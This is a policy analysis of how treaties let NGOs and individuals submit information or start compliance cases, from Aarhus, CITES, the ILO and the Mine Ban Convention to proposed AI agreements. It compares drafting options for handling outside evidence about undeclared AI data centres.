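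The second state in the invented case, which has read the NGO's report but not yet acted, could check the report's claims by ordering a new satellite image from a different company and asking the exporting country whether the eleven shipments took place. When it spoke in the Board, it would do well to say which claims it had confirmed and which it was taking on trust. If it had confirmed only the shipments, the other governments would know that the claim about the hall's purpose still rested on the NGO's reasoning.

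## Treaties that let NGOs or individuals submit information or start a case

No general rule of international law stops states from letting an NGO start a case under a treaty. States have let trade unions do so since 1919 and environmental groups since 2002. They could have put similar clauses in the nuclear, test-ban and chemical weapons agreements, but they reserved the formal steps for governments and secretariats.

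Four procedures outside arms control show how far states have been willing to let NGOs or individuals submit information or start a case. The Aarhus Convention (1998) protects the public's access to environmental information, decisions and courts. The Kyoto Protocol (1997) limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. CITES (1973) regulates trade in endangered species. The International Labour Organization (ILO) supervises treaties on working conditions.

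| | Aarhus | Kyoto | CITES | ILO, Article 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start a case | Any member of the public, a party or the secretariat | A party, or experts who review emissions figures | The secretariat or a party | A workers' or employers' organisation |
| What other NGOs may do | Start a case themselves | Submit factual and technical information | Send information to the secretariat | Help a union to file |
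| Grounds for rejection | Anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable, or incompatible with the Convention | Too little information, trivial or ill-founded, or no basis in the Protocol | Trivial or ill-founded | Wrong kind of sender, or a treaty the state has not ratified |
| Who screens | The Compliance Committee | A branch of the Compliance Committee | The secretariat, then the Standing Committee | Officers of the Governing Body |
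| The accused state's reply | Within five months, then comments on the draft findings | Written comments, a hearing and a limited appeal | "As soon as possible", then comments to the Standing Committee | A statement to the Governing Body |
| Strongest outcome | Suspension of special rights and privileges | Loss of emissions trading and a smaller future allowance | A recommendation that all parties suspend trade | Publication, or conversion into a complaint that can lead to a commission of inquiry |

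### Aarhus communications from the public

The Aarhus Convention's rules, set out in UNECE's *Review of Compliance* (2004), go furthest. UNECE, the UN's regional commission for Europe, provides the Convention's secretariat. "One or more members of the public" may send the Compliance Committee a complaint (a "communication") about a party's compliance, even if they are not victims of the breach. A party can opt out of this procedure for at most four years, so a government worried about complaints could join without facing them immediately. Committee members serve in a personal capacity. Environmental NGOs may nominate candidates, but the parties elect them.

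The sender must supply corroborating information. The Committee also considers whether the sender could have used domestic courts, and may decide that the matter belongs there for now, as Landmark Chambers' *The Compliance Committee and the exhaustion of domestic remedies* explains. The sender and the accused government may both take part in the Committee's discussions and comment on its draft findings, but neither helps write them.

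Most of the Committee's information is public, but a sender who fears persecution can ask it to keep the information and the sender's identity confidential. The Committee may not then show either to any party. It still can't accept anonymous communications, so it must know who the sender is. An engineer who wants to reveal something about her own country might accept this compromise if she trusted the Committee not to leak.

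Governments rarely complain about each other. A UNECE (2007) report on one of the Committee's meetings recorded no new submissions by parties about other parties and no referrals by the secretariat, while several communications from the public were under way. According to the Government of Ireland's *Consultation on the draft Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (ACCC) Plan of Action*, the Committee accepted nine cases against Ireland and rejected two between December 2013 and April 2025, and members of the public started all of them. In 2021 the parties endorsed findings in three of these cases, the first against Ireland to reach that stage, and asked for a plan of action. If only states could file, the Committee would have had very few cases. States have never used challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which may reflect the same reluctance.

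### One communication, from 2008 to 2021

In December 2008 ClientEarth, an environmental law NGO, complained about the European Union, which is a party to the Convention. People and NGOs could rarely challenge EU environmental decisions in the EU's courts, because the courts accepted cases only from those individually affected by a decision. A decision about pesticides affects millions of people in much the same way, so almost nobody qualified.

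In the first part of its findings, issued in 2011, the Committee concluded that the EU would be in breach if its courts kept to this approach, but it waited for the outcome of pending cases that might change it. ClientEarth's *The EU in violation of the access to justice provisions* (2016) reports that in June 2016 the Committee adopted draft findings that neither the courts' rulings nor the Aarhus Regulation, the EU's law on applying the Convention, complied with the Convention.

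In its final findings, issued in March 2017, the Committee called for changes to the Regulation. In *Compliance Committee of the Aarhus Convention rules EU in breach*, ClientEarth said it was disappointed that the Committee would not find one article of the Regulation, on going to the EU's courts, inconsistent with the Convention.

The findings then went to the Meeting of the Parties, where governments decide whether to endorse them. In September 2017 the EU asked the meeting to take note of the findings rather than endorse them. Other parties objected, and the meeting put off the decision for four years. In October 2021 the EU amended the Regulation so that NGOs could ask its institutions to reconsider a much wider range of decisions. The parties endorsed the findings later that month.

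An NGO had helped to change EU law without a binding judgment, but it took nearly 13 years, and the EU, as the accused party, was powerful enough to delay the endorsement. The amendment also left out decisions on state aid (government subsidies to companies). McGlone's *State aids and access to justice* reports that two other NGOs had already complained about these decisions, and that the Committee again found the EU in breach.

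The Meeting of the Parties went further against Belarus. In August 2021 a Belarusian court dissolved Ecohome, an NGO that had campaigned against a nuclear power plant. That October the parties decided to suspend Belarus's special rights and privileges from February 2022 unless it reversed the dissolution. Belarus left the Convention instead, and its people lost the right to complain and their other rights under the treaty.

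### Kyoto and CITES, where NGOs may inform but not accuse

Under the Kyoto Protocol, an NGO could not open a case, but it could send information to the branch of the Compliance Committee that was handling one. The committee had a facilitative branch, which gave advice, and an enforcement branch, which could impose penalties. Climate Action Network, an alliance of environmental NGOs, called the opportunities for public participation "potentially significant" in a briefing written before the procedure began.

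By 2012 the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch had taken up questions about eight countries, all raised by the official reviewers of emissions figures. Most of the questions were technical, such as whether a national inventory met the rules, and the reviewers already had the data relevant to them. Greece lost its right to trade emissions for about seven months in 2008 because its inventory system was inadequate.

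Accused countries had strong protection. A decision by the enforcement branch needed three quarters of the votes overall, a majority among members from industrialised countries and a majority among the rest. Climate Action Network saw the double majority as a safeguard against politically motivated decisions. In some cases, a country could also appeal to the full meeting of the parties. Croatia did so, but the meeting ran out of time to decide, according to a paper from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC). Croatia later withdrew the appeal.

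The Paris Agreement's compliance committee has no comparable clause on information from NGOs. States can evidently narrow such access when they write the next treaty.

CITES has a looser rule. Under Article XIII, the secretariat acts "in the light of information received" (CITES, 1973), and the article does not say from whom. If the secretariat is satisfied that trade is harming a listed species, or that a country is not carrying out the Convention effectively, it must inform the authorities of the country concerned, which must reply with any relevant facts as soon as possible. The article sets no deadline, as CITES's *Conf. 11.3*, a resolution on enforcement, acknowledges.

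If the country does too little, the secretariat takes the matter to the Standing Committee, a group of governments that acts between the main conferences. Under CITES's non-binding compliance guide, the committee rejects trivial or ill-founded matters and lets the country comment on the rest. It can offer help, issue a warning or, in persistent cases, recommend that all parties suspend trade with the country in some or all listed species. Mexico faced such a recommendation in March 2023 over illegal fishing that was killing the vaquita, a nearly extinct porpoise. NGOs had campaigned on the issue for years. The recommendation lasted about two weeks, until Mexico produced a better plan.

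More than 30 such recommendations were in place in January 2024, according to Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat. He notes that the Convention does not oblige parties to follow them, though they are expected to. NGOs contribute systematically as well as through campaigns. TRAFFIC, an NGO that monitors wildlife trade, runs a database of ivory seizures and analyses the data, which come largely from governments. The database helps to determine which countries must write action plans, and a country that neglects its plan can face a trade suspension.

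Scanlon also describes complaints about fairness at a Standing Committee meeting in November 2023, where governments questioned the secretariat's "findings of fact" and its reasons for raising particular cases. He warns that countries may stop inviting the secretariat's staff to visit if they think the process has become adversarial. A secretariat that acts on outside information has to defend its choice of cases, even if an NGO did the original research.

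### Unions and employers at the ILO

Article 24 of the ILO's Constitution lets an "industrial association of employers or of workers" file a representation, a formal allegation that a member state has failed to observe a labour treaty it has ratified. The association can be a small union or an international federation. A human rights NGO cannot file a representation, but it can give its research to a union that can.

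The representation must be in writing, cite Article 24 and meet the other conditions listed in FIDH's *Representations regarding violations of ILO conventions*. FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, counts 252 representations to date. The officers of the Governing Body, who come from governments, employers and workers, report on whether each one is admissible. A committee with one member from each group can then examine it together with the government's reply. The IOE (2017), which represents employers, reported a sharp increase in representations from unions and a heavier workload for the ILO.

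If the government sends no satisfactory reply, the Governing Body may publish the representation and any reply it received. It can also treat the representation as a complaint, a separate procedure that can lead to a commission of inquiry. Workers' delegates to the ILO's annual conference can file complaints directly, and in 1996 a group of them filed one about forced labour in Myanmar. A commission of inquiry confirmed the practice, and in 2000 the conference called on governments, employers and unions to review their relations with the country.

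Unions and employers have had seats and votes at the ILO, alongside governments, since it was founded, which makes their right to complain less surprising. No arms control organisation gives NGOs a comparable role.

### The Mine Ban Convention

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines is more relevant, because it is a weapons treaty and governments use NGO research heavily in applying it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which helped bring about the treaty, publishes *Landmine Monitor* every year. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mines terrestres* (2026), the 2026 edition recorded nearly 7,000 people killed or injured in 2025. A paper for the parties' first review conference (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2004) cited the *Monitor* as evidence that fewer mines were being laid. At the Oslo Review Conference in 2019, the parties' own survey used the ICBL's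 information on which countries still produced anti-personnel mines.

But only a state party can use the compliance clause, Article 8. It can send another party a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other party has 28 days to reply. A meeting of the parties can later authorise a fact-finding mission by majority vote. For 26 years after the treaty took effect, no state sent such a request. Human Rights Watch (2018) asked the parties why they were not questioning countries that kept mines supposedly for training but never used them for that purpose. It could ask this from the floor, but it could not trigger the 28-day deadline.

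The parties preferred informal talks, and in 2014 they created a Committee on Cooperative Compliance to handle them, according to ICBL's *Fulfil Other Treaty Obligations*. The committee's five member governments consider whether a compliance concern is "potentially credible". The committee's mandate, reproduced in its *Preliminary Observations* (2025), does not restrict where a concern may come from, and NGO reports have led to much of its work.

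When the ICBL alleged that Sudan's army had laid mines, Sudan set up an investigation board under its national mine action centre. The board, made up mostly of NGOs and other civil society groups, found no new mines in the areas it investigated, but fighting kept it out of three others. In January 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian forces had apparently used rockets to scatter thousands of mines around the city of Izium. The committee wrote to Ukraine within a month. Ukraine replied that it had no information confirming the report, and later said that prosecutors were investigating.

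The Committee on Cooperative Compliance's *Activities and Priorities for Implementation 2025-2026* (2025) reports that the committee met Human Rights Watch and the ICBL in June 2025 to discuss Ukraine. By then it had spent more than two years on the allegation without reaching a finding. NGOs had persuaded governments to ask questions, which is more than many arms control treaties provide for, but they could do little about slow or empty answers.

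Thailand's government, which had casualties of its own, made the first request under Article 8. It accused Cambodia of laying new mines near their border, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote to the Secretary-General on 24 July 2025. The Delegation of Thailand (2025) later said it had added evidence from third parties, including ASEAN observers, to make the process more impartial.

Cambodia's ambassador, Dara In, dismissed Thailand's evidence as "entirely unilateral" because neither Cambodia nor neutral experts had seen the sites. He also argued that Thailand should have tried direct consultation first. Cambodia was itself one of the compliance committee's five members in 2025, which made the committee look less neutral. Cambodia was still rejecting the allegations on 3 December 2026, according to the Cambodian news site CEN (2026). The dispute became politicised even though only states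 could use the clause, and the main argument was about independent evidence, which an NGO can sometimes supply.

### Whether security treaties could borrow these rules

A government might accept all this and still argue that nuclear and chemical weapons are different, and its best argument is probably secrecy. A ministry accused of withholding a report on a landfill can usually defend itself in public, but a country accused of hiding an enrichment plant may have to reveal industrial designs or the purpose of a military site to clear itself. The IAEA would have to keep such an answer confidential, so it could not send its draft findings to an NGO for comment, which the Aarhus Committee is required to do.

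That is a good reason not to copy the whole Aarhus procedure, but its early steps reveal no secrets. A secretariat could confirm that it has received an NGO's report and say whether the report is admissible, without showing the NGO anything the accused state says afterwards.

Weak sanctions only partly explain why some treaties let people outside government raise a case. Most Aarhus cases end in advice or recommendations, and the convention's rules favour "non-confrontational" measures. An IAEA finding can take a country to the Security Council, so governments understandably want more control over how a case begins. But a country can lose much of its wildlife trade through a CITES case, and the complaint about Myanmar led to one of the severest measures the ILO has ever taken. In each case, those who raised the matter had no power to punish, and bodies on which governments sit had to agree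 before any penalty followed.

Whether individuals or NGOs can start a case may depend more on whom the treaty benefits. The Aarhus Convention gives rights to individuals, and labour treaties protect workers. If a ministry refuses someone a document, she is the natural person to complain, and foreign governments have little reason to do it for her. Under CITES and the Kyoto Protocol, states owe their duties mainly to each other, and NGOs may only supply information. Arms control treaties are more like CITES and Kyoto, so a right to submit information would have better precedents than a right to start a case. Four procedures are a small sample, though, and states could still grant broader rights in a security treaty.

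Governments may also fear that a rival will use an NGO as a front, or that the secretariat will receive more bad reports than it can handle. Screening helps with both. The Aarhus Committee can turn away abusive and manifestly unreasonable communications, and CITES can reject trivial ones. The right of reply also helps, because the accused state can point out a misread photograph or explain a shipment before anyone reaches a conclusion. Neither protects a state's reputation once an accusation is public. But NGOs can already publish accusations on their own, and a formal procedure would at least put the state's answer on record beside the charge.

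Uneven scrutiny is harder to fix. Countries with active NGOs and a free press attract more complaints, so Ireland's cases don't show that it treats environmental campaigners worse than Belarus did. Commercial satellites reduce the imbalance for weapons sites because they can photograph closed countries too. But leaks and company records are still easier to get from open countries, whose governments might reasonably object to a system that examined them most closely.

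The deadlines would also need to be shorter. Five months is reasonable for explaining a planning decision, but traces of a nuclear test or of work at a chemical plant could disappear long before then.

With these changes, a rule like Article XIII of CITES could help in the case of the undeclared hall. Once the secretariat was satisfied that there was a problem and passed on the NGO's information, the country would have to reply with the relevant facts, whether or not it had declared the site. It could no longer answer, as it can under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, that it has no report to clarify. However, a weapons treaty would have to drop the CITES provision that a country must supply those facts only insofar as its "laws permit", because a state with a secret enrichment plant would almost certainly have a law against discussing it.

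## What AI treaty proposals and AI laws now say about outside information

No international agreement on AI yet lets anyone inspect a suspicious data centre. So far there are only a few understandings between the United States and China, some detailed proposals by researchers, and European rules that let people complain about AI companies but give no power to send inspectors into a foreign state.

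### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

At a September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The two governments announced this in nearly identical words, although the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

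Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged that AI stay under human control, but it mentions no joint rule on military use. Neither side has explained how the commitment would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December.

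None of this is verification. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each country to warn the other about serious incidents with its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If an American newspaper found a secret Chinese data centre, the US government could raise the story in the dialogue, but no published rule would give China a deadline for answering or require it to allow an inspection.

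### The fullest draft treaty

Detailed rules on outside information exist only in proposals. The most complete is the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction and wants governments to halt work on it. They present the text as an illustration and accept that governments are not ready to sign it.

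The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. It would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The second rule would make an NGO's work easier, because the NGO would only have to show that the chips were there, not what they were being used for.

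A technical body would collect information and run the monitoring. An Executive Council would sit above it, with only the United States and China as members at first, and could admit others later.

#### Whose information counts

Article X of the draft calls two sources of information "key": member governments' own monitoring and individuals who provide evidence of dangerous AI activities. Neither Article X nor Article XI, which covers disputes, names NGOs or the press.

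The draft by Scher and colleagues defines protected whistleblowers as employees, contractors, officials and "other persons with material information". An NGO's image analyst could therefore probably claim protection as an individual, although the NGO itself could not. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or threaten whistleblowers, or use confidentiality agreements to silence them, and member states must offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. Scher and colleagues included these rules partly because nothing in nuclear safeguards protects informants from their own governments.

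But the protection covers only information given to "the coalition or a Party". The coalition consists of the treaty's members and its organs. An engineer who tells a newspaper about a hidden data centre does not clearly qualify, even if the technical body's analysts read the article. The reporter gets no protection for publishing it.

Whistleblowers who do use the official channel could still be identified. They may report anonymously, and the technical body must protect their identities. But the same article requires the body to give the United States and China everything it receives, and states that the body "does not filter or withhold information" from them. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret hall in her own province, the body could remove her name but would still have to send the report to Beijing, where officials might work out who could have known its contents. The draft does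 not say whether the duty to protect identities or the duty to share information prevails.

Two less obvious clauses would also support the use of outside information. Article IV would require a government that discovers a training run above the limits, through its own verification "or otherwise", to report it to the technical body and halt it. If a local journalist's story led a government to such a run, the duty would apply as it would after an official audit. The draft also defines national technical means as capabilities "employed by" the parties, without requiring them to own the equipment. A commercial satellite image would therefore be easier to count as national technical means than it is under the test-ban treaty.

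#### From credible information to an inspection

Article X allows a challenge inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". It does not define "credible" or limit who may supply the information. A case can reach the Executive Council either through a member government's request for an inspection or through analysis by the technical body that prompts the Council to consider one. An NGO's finding could therefore reach the Council without any government adopting it, if the technical body's analysts took it seriously. The Council could then ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter.

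The obstacle is that the Council must approve every inspection by consensus. Its only two members are the United States and China, the countries that lead in AI, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Nothing in the article stops a member from voting on its own case. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the chemical treaty's challenge inspection, but under that treaty the accused state has no vote.

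A serious argument for this rule is that neither country would be likely to join an agreement that let others send inspectors into its laboratories against its will, and an agreement without these two countries would achieve little. Both would also keep their own intelligence efforts, which the draft expressly protects. But even if an NGO in a third country sent excellent evidence about a hall in Nevada or Guizhou, the accused government could stop the inspection without giving a reason.

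The NGO's chances would be better if the hall were in a smaller country. Once the Council called for an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. The searches would make it hard to smuggle out thousands of chips, but not to delete records. Both the inspected country and the government that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The draft does not specify who gives the second approval when the process began with the technical body's analysis instead of a government's request. No country can receive more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit, so inspections based on weak reports would leave fewer for strong ones.

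#### Formal concerns and the use of force

Under Article XI, only a member government can raise a formal concern about another. The other government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical treaty allows. Even five days may be slow, because by the draft's figures 10,000 H100s could reach the banned amount of training in about 1.2 days, so a run could start and finish before the answer was due. But a government could skip this step and request an inspection immediately. The chips would also probably still be there after the run, and keeping them outside a monitored facility would itself be a breach.

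The draft's rules on force are harder to defend. Under Article XII, a member that has "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence may sabotage or even bomb it. Except in an emergency, the member should try measures such as sanctions first, but it does not need the Council's approval to attack. A government could be denied an inspection because one Council member objected, and then attack the same building based on the same satellite images. It would have to publish a statement naming its targets and purpose, but would not have to publish its evidence.

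The Council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues regard military action as a last resort and argue that stating the threat openly will deter cheating. That may be so, but the draft does not oblige an attacker to check an outside finding or show it to anyone, and the British dossier on Iraq shows how carelessly governments can use other people's research before a war.

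### Useful information and information with legal standing

Research on verifying AI agreements has focused mostly on which sources would expose a violation, and researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect both to be effective and say they have strong precedent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include both among six main layers of verification, along with national intelligence, but call the effectiveness of all three unclear. The effectiveness of a whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

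In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. He suggests copying a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But those informants mostly report companies to a government that can protect them. Someone who exposes her own government's secret project takes a much greater risk, so Baker and colleagues' caution seems justified. Scher and colleagues make a similar concession about their draft treaty, writing that precedents show a measure is feasible but not that it will work.

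Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open-source information among "less robust" mechanisms that could supplement the six layers. Scher thinks open sources might help catch people who do not hide what they are doing, such as researchers who keep publishing banned results out of conviction.

How much an NGO could find would depend on the project's size. Scher and colleagues consider satellite images very useful for finding sites with 10,000 H100s or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and not useful at 100. Large sites need conspicuous power lines and cooling equipment. Customs records also have gaps. The same draft estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Banned research would be even harder to spot from outside. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing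 power than eight H100s provide.

These judgements all concern usefulness, and a useful source may still have little legal standing. Scher writes that the IAEA's practice of analysing scientific literature "can cleanly adapt" to AI research. That is technically plausible, but the IAEA's right to use such material rests on an argument from silence that some lawyers still dispute. An AI agreement that copied the practice without a supporting clause would probably face the same dispute.

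The ranking may also change when the task is to convince other governments rather than to find a site. Baker and colleagues note that third parties struggle to verify national intelligence, whereas any government can check an image that an NGO has published.

One of Scher's suggestions, international search warrants, concerns legal standing. A judge appointed with the host country's consent might approve them. The judge would need a standard for deciding whether an NGO's report justified a search, a decision the draft treaty leaves to the two governments on the Council.

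### Complaints and alerts under the EU's AI Act

The European Union already has binding rules on who may report a suspected breach, though they apply to companies and public bodies, not to rival states. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, enforce much of the Act. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the makers of general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

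| Who may act | What they may do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Any person or organisation (Article 85) | Complain to a market surveillance authority | The authority must take the complaint into account |
| A company that builds on another company's model (Article 89) | Send a reasoned complaint about the model's maker | The AI Office may investigate |
| The scientific panel (Article 90) | Send the AI Office a "qualified alert" | The Commission may use its investigative powers |
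| Somebody who learned of a breach through work (Article 87) | Report it under the EU's whistleblower law | Protection against retaliation |

Article 85 of the EU AI Act is broader than any arms control provision. An NGO or a newspaper can file a complaint in its own name if it has grounds to think somebody has broken the Act, even if it is not a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not oblige it to open a case or reach a decision.

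This right is least useful against the most powerful models, which an international agreement would be most likely to cover. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for the makers of these models, and the Article 89 right to complain about those makers belongs to companies that build products on their models. An NGO could ask a national authority to refer its complaint to the Commission. It might also be able to complain about a finished product, such as a chatbot, if the same company makes both the model and the product, because the AI Office then has the powers of a market surveillance authority.

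Otherwise, an NGO's best route is the scientific panel, a group of independent experts selected by the Commission. The panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the EU AI Act's stricter rules. This threshold is low, and the panel does not have to prove a breach. The alert must give reasons and relevant facts, but Article 90 does not restrict where the facts come from. An NGO could therefore give its research to the panel, which could adopt it much as a government adopts a finding under an arms control treaty, although the panel's members act as experts rather than as representatives of states.

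The Commission decides whether to act on an alert. If it does, it can demand documents, test the model and ask for access to its source code. It can fine the maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No single member state can veto an investigation.

Scher and colleagues cite recital 172 of the Act as a precedent for their whistleblower rules. A recital only explains a law's purpose, and the binding rule is Article 87, which applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers people who get their information through their work, including contractors, suppliers and job applicants. It would not cover an NGO analyst who spotted a data centre in a satellite image, but the draft treaty arguably would.

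In other ways it gives informants more. It can protect a worker who goes public, for instance if she reported the problem to the authorities and they did not act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. National authorities must also tell her what they have done about her report, normally within three months.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention binds only those that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council members. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no inspectors.

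A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, reviews how the convention is working. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations, help to settle disputes and work with outside groups, including through public hearings "where appropriate". An NGO could use a hearing to say that a government's report had left something out, but the convention does not oblige the government to reply and gives the NGO no right to open a case. Parties that disagree about the convention must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means.

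Individuals have more direct rights at the national level. Each party must give people an effective way to complain to the authorities if an AI system has violated their human rights. It must also have one or more independent bodies to oversee compliance. The complaint procedures are for people whom an AI system has harmed, so they would not obviously help an NGO whose only complaint was that a building held undeclared chips.

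The same hall could fall outside both European instruments if an army used it. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The convention excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

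## Drafting options for an AI agreement

An express clause on outside information would spare an AI agreement a dispute like the long one over what information the IAEA may use. Negotiators would have at least four options for wording it.

The four clauses below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and their wording is illustrative. They assume an agreement under which governments declare every large group of AI chips and a secretariat keeps the register. Under this agreement, any government may question another and get an answer within ten days, and a council of governments decides on inspections.

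### Four clauses

A states-only clause would keep outsiders out of the procedure altogether:

> *Illustrative:* Apart from declarations and its own monitoring, the Secretariat shall consider only information that a Party submits.

An any-source clause would leave the choice to the secretariat:

> *Illustrative:* The Secretariat may consider relevant information from any source and may ask a Party to clarify any matter that the information raises. The Party shall answer within ten days.

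A duty-to-screen clause would take away the secretariat's freedom to ignore what it receives. It would keep the ten-day deadline for the country's answer:

> *Illustrative:* Any person or organisation may submit information. Within 30 days the Secretariat shall decide whether the information justifies a question to the Party concerned and, if so, put the question. It shall record its reasons and send the submitter a reasoned answer.

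An accredited-body clause would add a right for selected organisations to start the clarification procedure themselves:

> *Illustrative:* An accredited organisation may put a question to a Party through the Secretariat, which shall forward it within two days if it is in proper form. The Party shall answer the Secretariat within ten days.

| | States only | Any source | Duty to screen | Accredited bodies |
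|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission: who may hand it in? | Governments | Anyone, but the secretariat need not open it | Anyone | Anyone |
| Use: may the verifiers consider it? | Only if a government submits it | Yes | Yes, and they must screen it | Yes, and they must screen it or forward the question |
| Demand: can it support a request for answers or access? | Answers, if a government asks | Answers, if the secretariat chooses to ask | Answers, if it passes the screen | Answers, whenever an accredited body asks in proper form |
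| Citation: who may invoke it formally? | Governments | Governments and the secretariat | Governments and the secretariat | Governments, the secretariat and, in its question, the accredited body |
| Proof: what can it establish? | Whatever the council accepts | Whatever the council accepts | The same; passing the screen proves nothing | The same; accreditation proves nothing |

None of the four gives an outsider a right to an inspection. The council could still rely on an outside finding when deciding on an inspection, but under the states-only clause a government would have to present the finding first.

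In the any-source clause, the secretariat's right to question countries is as important as its right to read outside information. Without the right to question, it could study an NGO's report but have no power to ask the country about it, as can happen to the IAEA where no Additional Protocol is in force.

The "reasoned answer" in the duty-to-screen clause would cover only the decision whether to ask the country about the information, not the country's reply. That would still be more than the IAEA tells anyone. If the secretariat wrote that the images were genuine but the equipment also suited an ordinary data centre, the NGO would know what evidence was missing and could try again.

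Negotiators drafting the accredited-body clause would have to decide who grants accreditation. If the council granted it by consensus, any member could keep out groups that had embarrassed it. An independent panel would be safer if it applied published criteria, such as disclosure of funding, a documented method and a record of correcting mistakes.

### An undeclared data centre under each clause

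Suppose that the undeclared hall is a data centre missing from the country's register. An NGO buys satellite images and sees cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks data centres, these three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. A newspaper finds the permits for the generators and the power connection. It also interviews a technician who used to work in the hall, who says the racks hold AI chips.

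The NGO estimates from the number and type of cooling units that the computers can draw about 65 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, so the hall could hold about 50,000 of them. Epoch AI reports that its own power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Applied here, that margin gives a range of roughly 36,000 to 70,000 chips. The uncertainty makes little legal difference, because even the lower figure is more than 2,000 times the 16 chips that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility.

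Whether the hall holds AI chips or ordinary servers matters a great deal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that satellite images cannot show the chips inside a building. Only the technician claims to have seen them, so the most important part of the accusation rests on one person's word.

The hall could also be too new to appear on the register. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires countries to update their registers at least every 90 days, so a recent site might be missing even if the country had not breached the agreement. But it also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. The secretariat could check whether the country had announced a delivery.

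Comparing permits with pictures has already exposed discrepancies at data centres. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Memphis site, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines. In New Jersey, Simon (2026), in *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law’*, used a thermal drone camera to show that at least 45 of a site's 62 unpermitted generators were running. Both findings concerned pollution rules, and local people could complain to authorities with power over the companies, whereas a treaty secretariat would have to deal with a government.

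Under the states-only clause, the secretariat's analysts may not compare the newspaper's story with the register, although they would probably spot the missing entry within minutes. Another government has to adopt the newspaper's finding and question the country about it. The country must then say within ten days what the building is for and whether it holds more AI chips than the limit. If every government that has read the story prefers to stay on good terms with the country, the country will not be questioned.

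Under the any-source clause, an analyst can check a news story against the register the day it appears, and the secretariat may write to the country to ask how many AI chips are in the hall, when they arrived and why the country did not declare them. The secretariat may also do nothing, and nobody outside would find out. This is a serious risk if the country is powerful. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, fund the technical body's regular budget, can recall its head and can each veto its decisions. The head might easily find reasons not to question either government.

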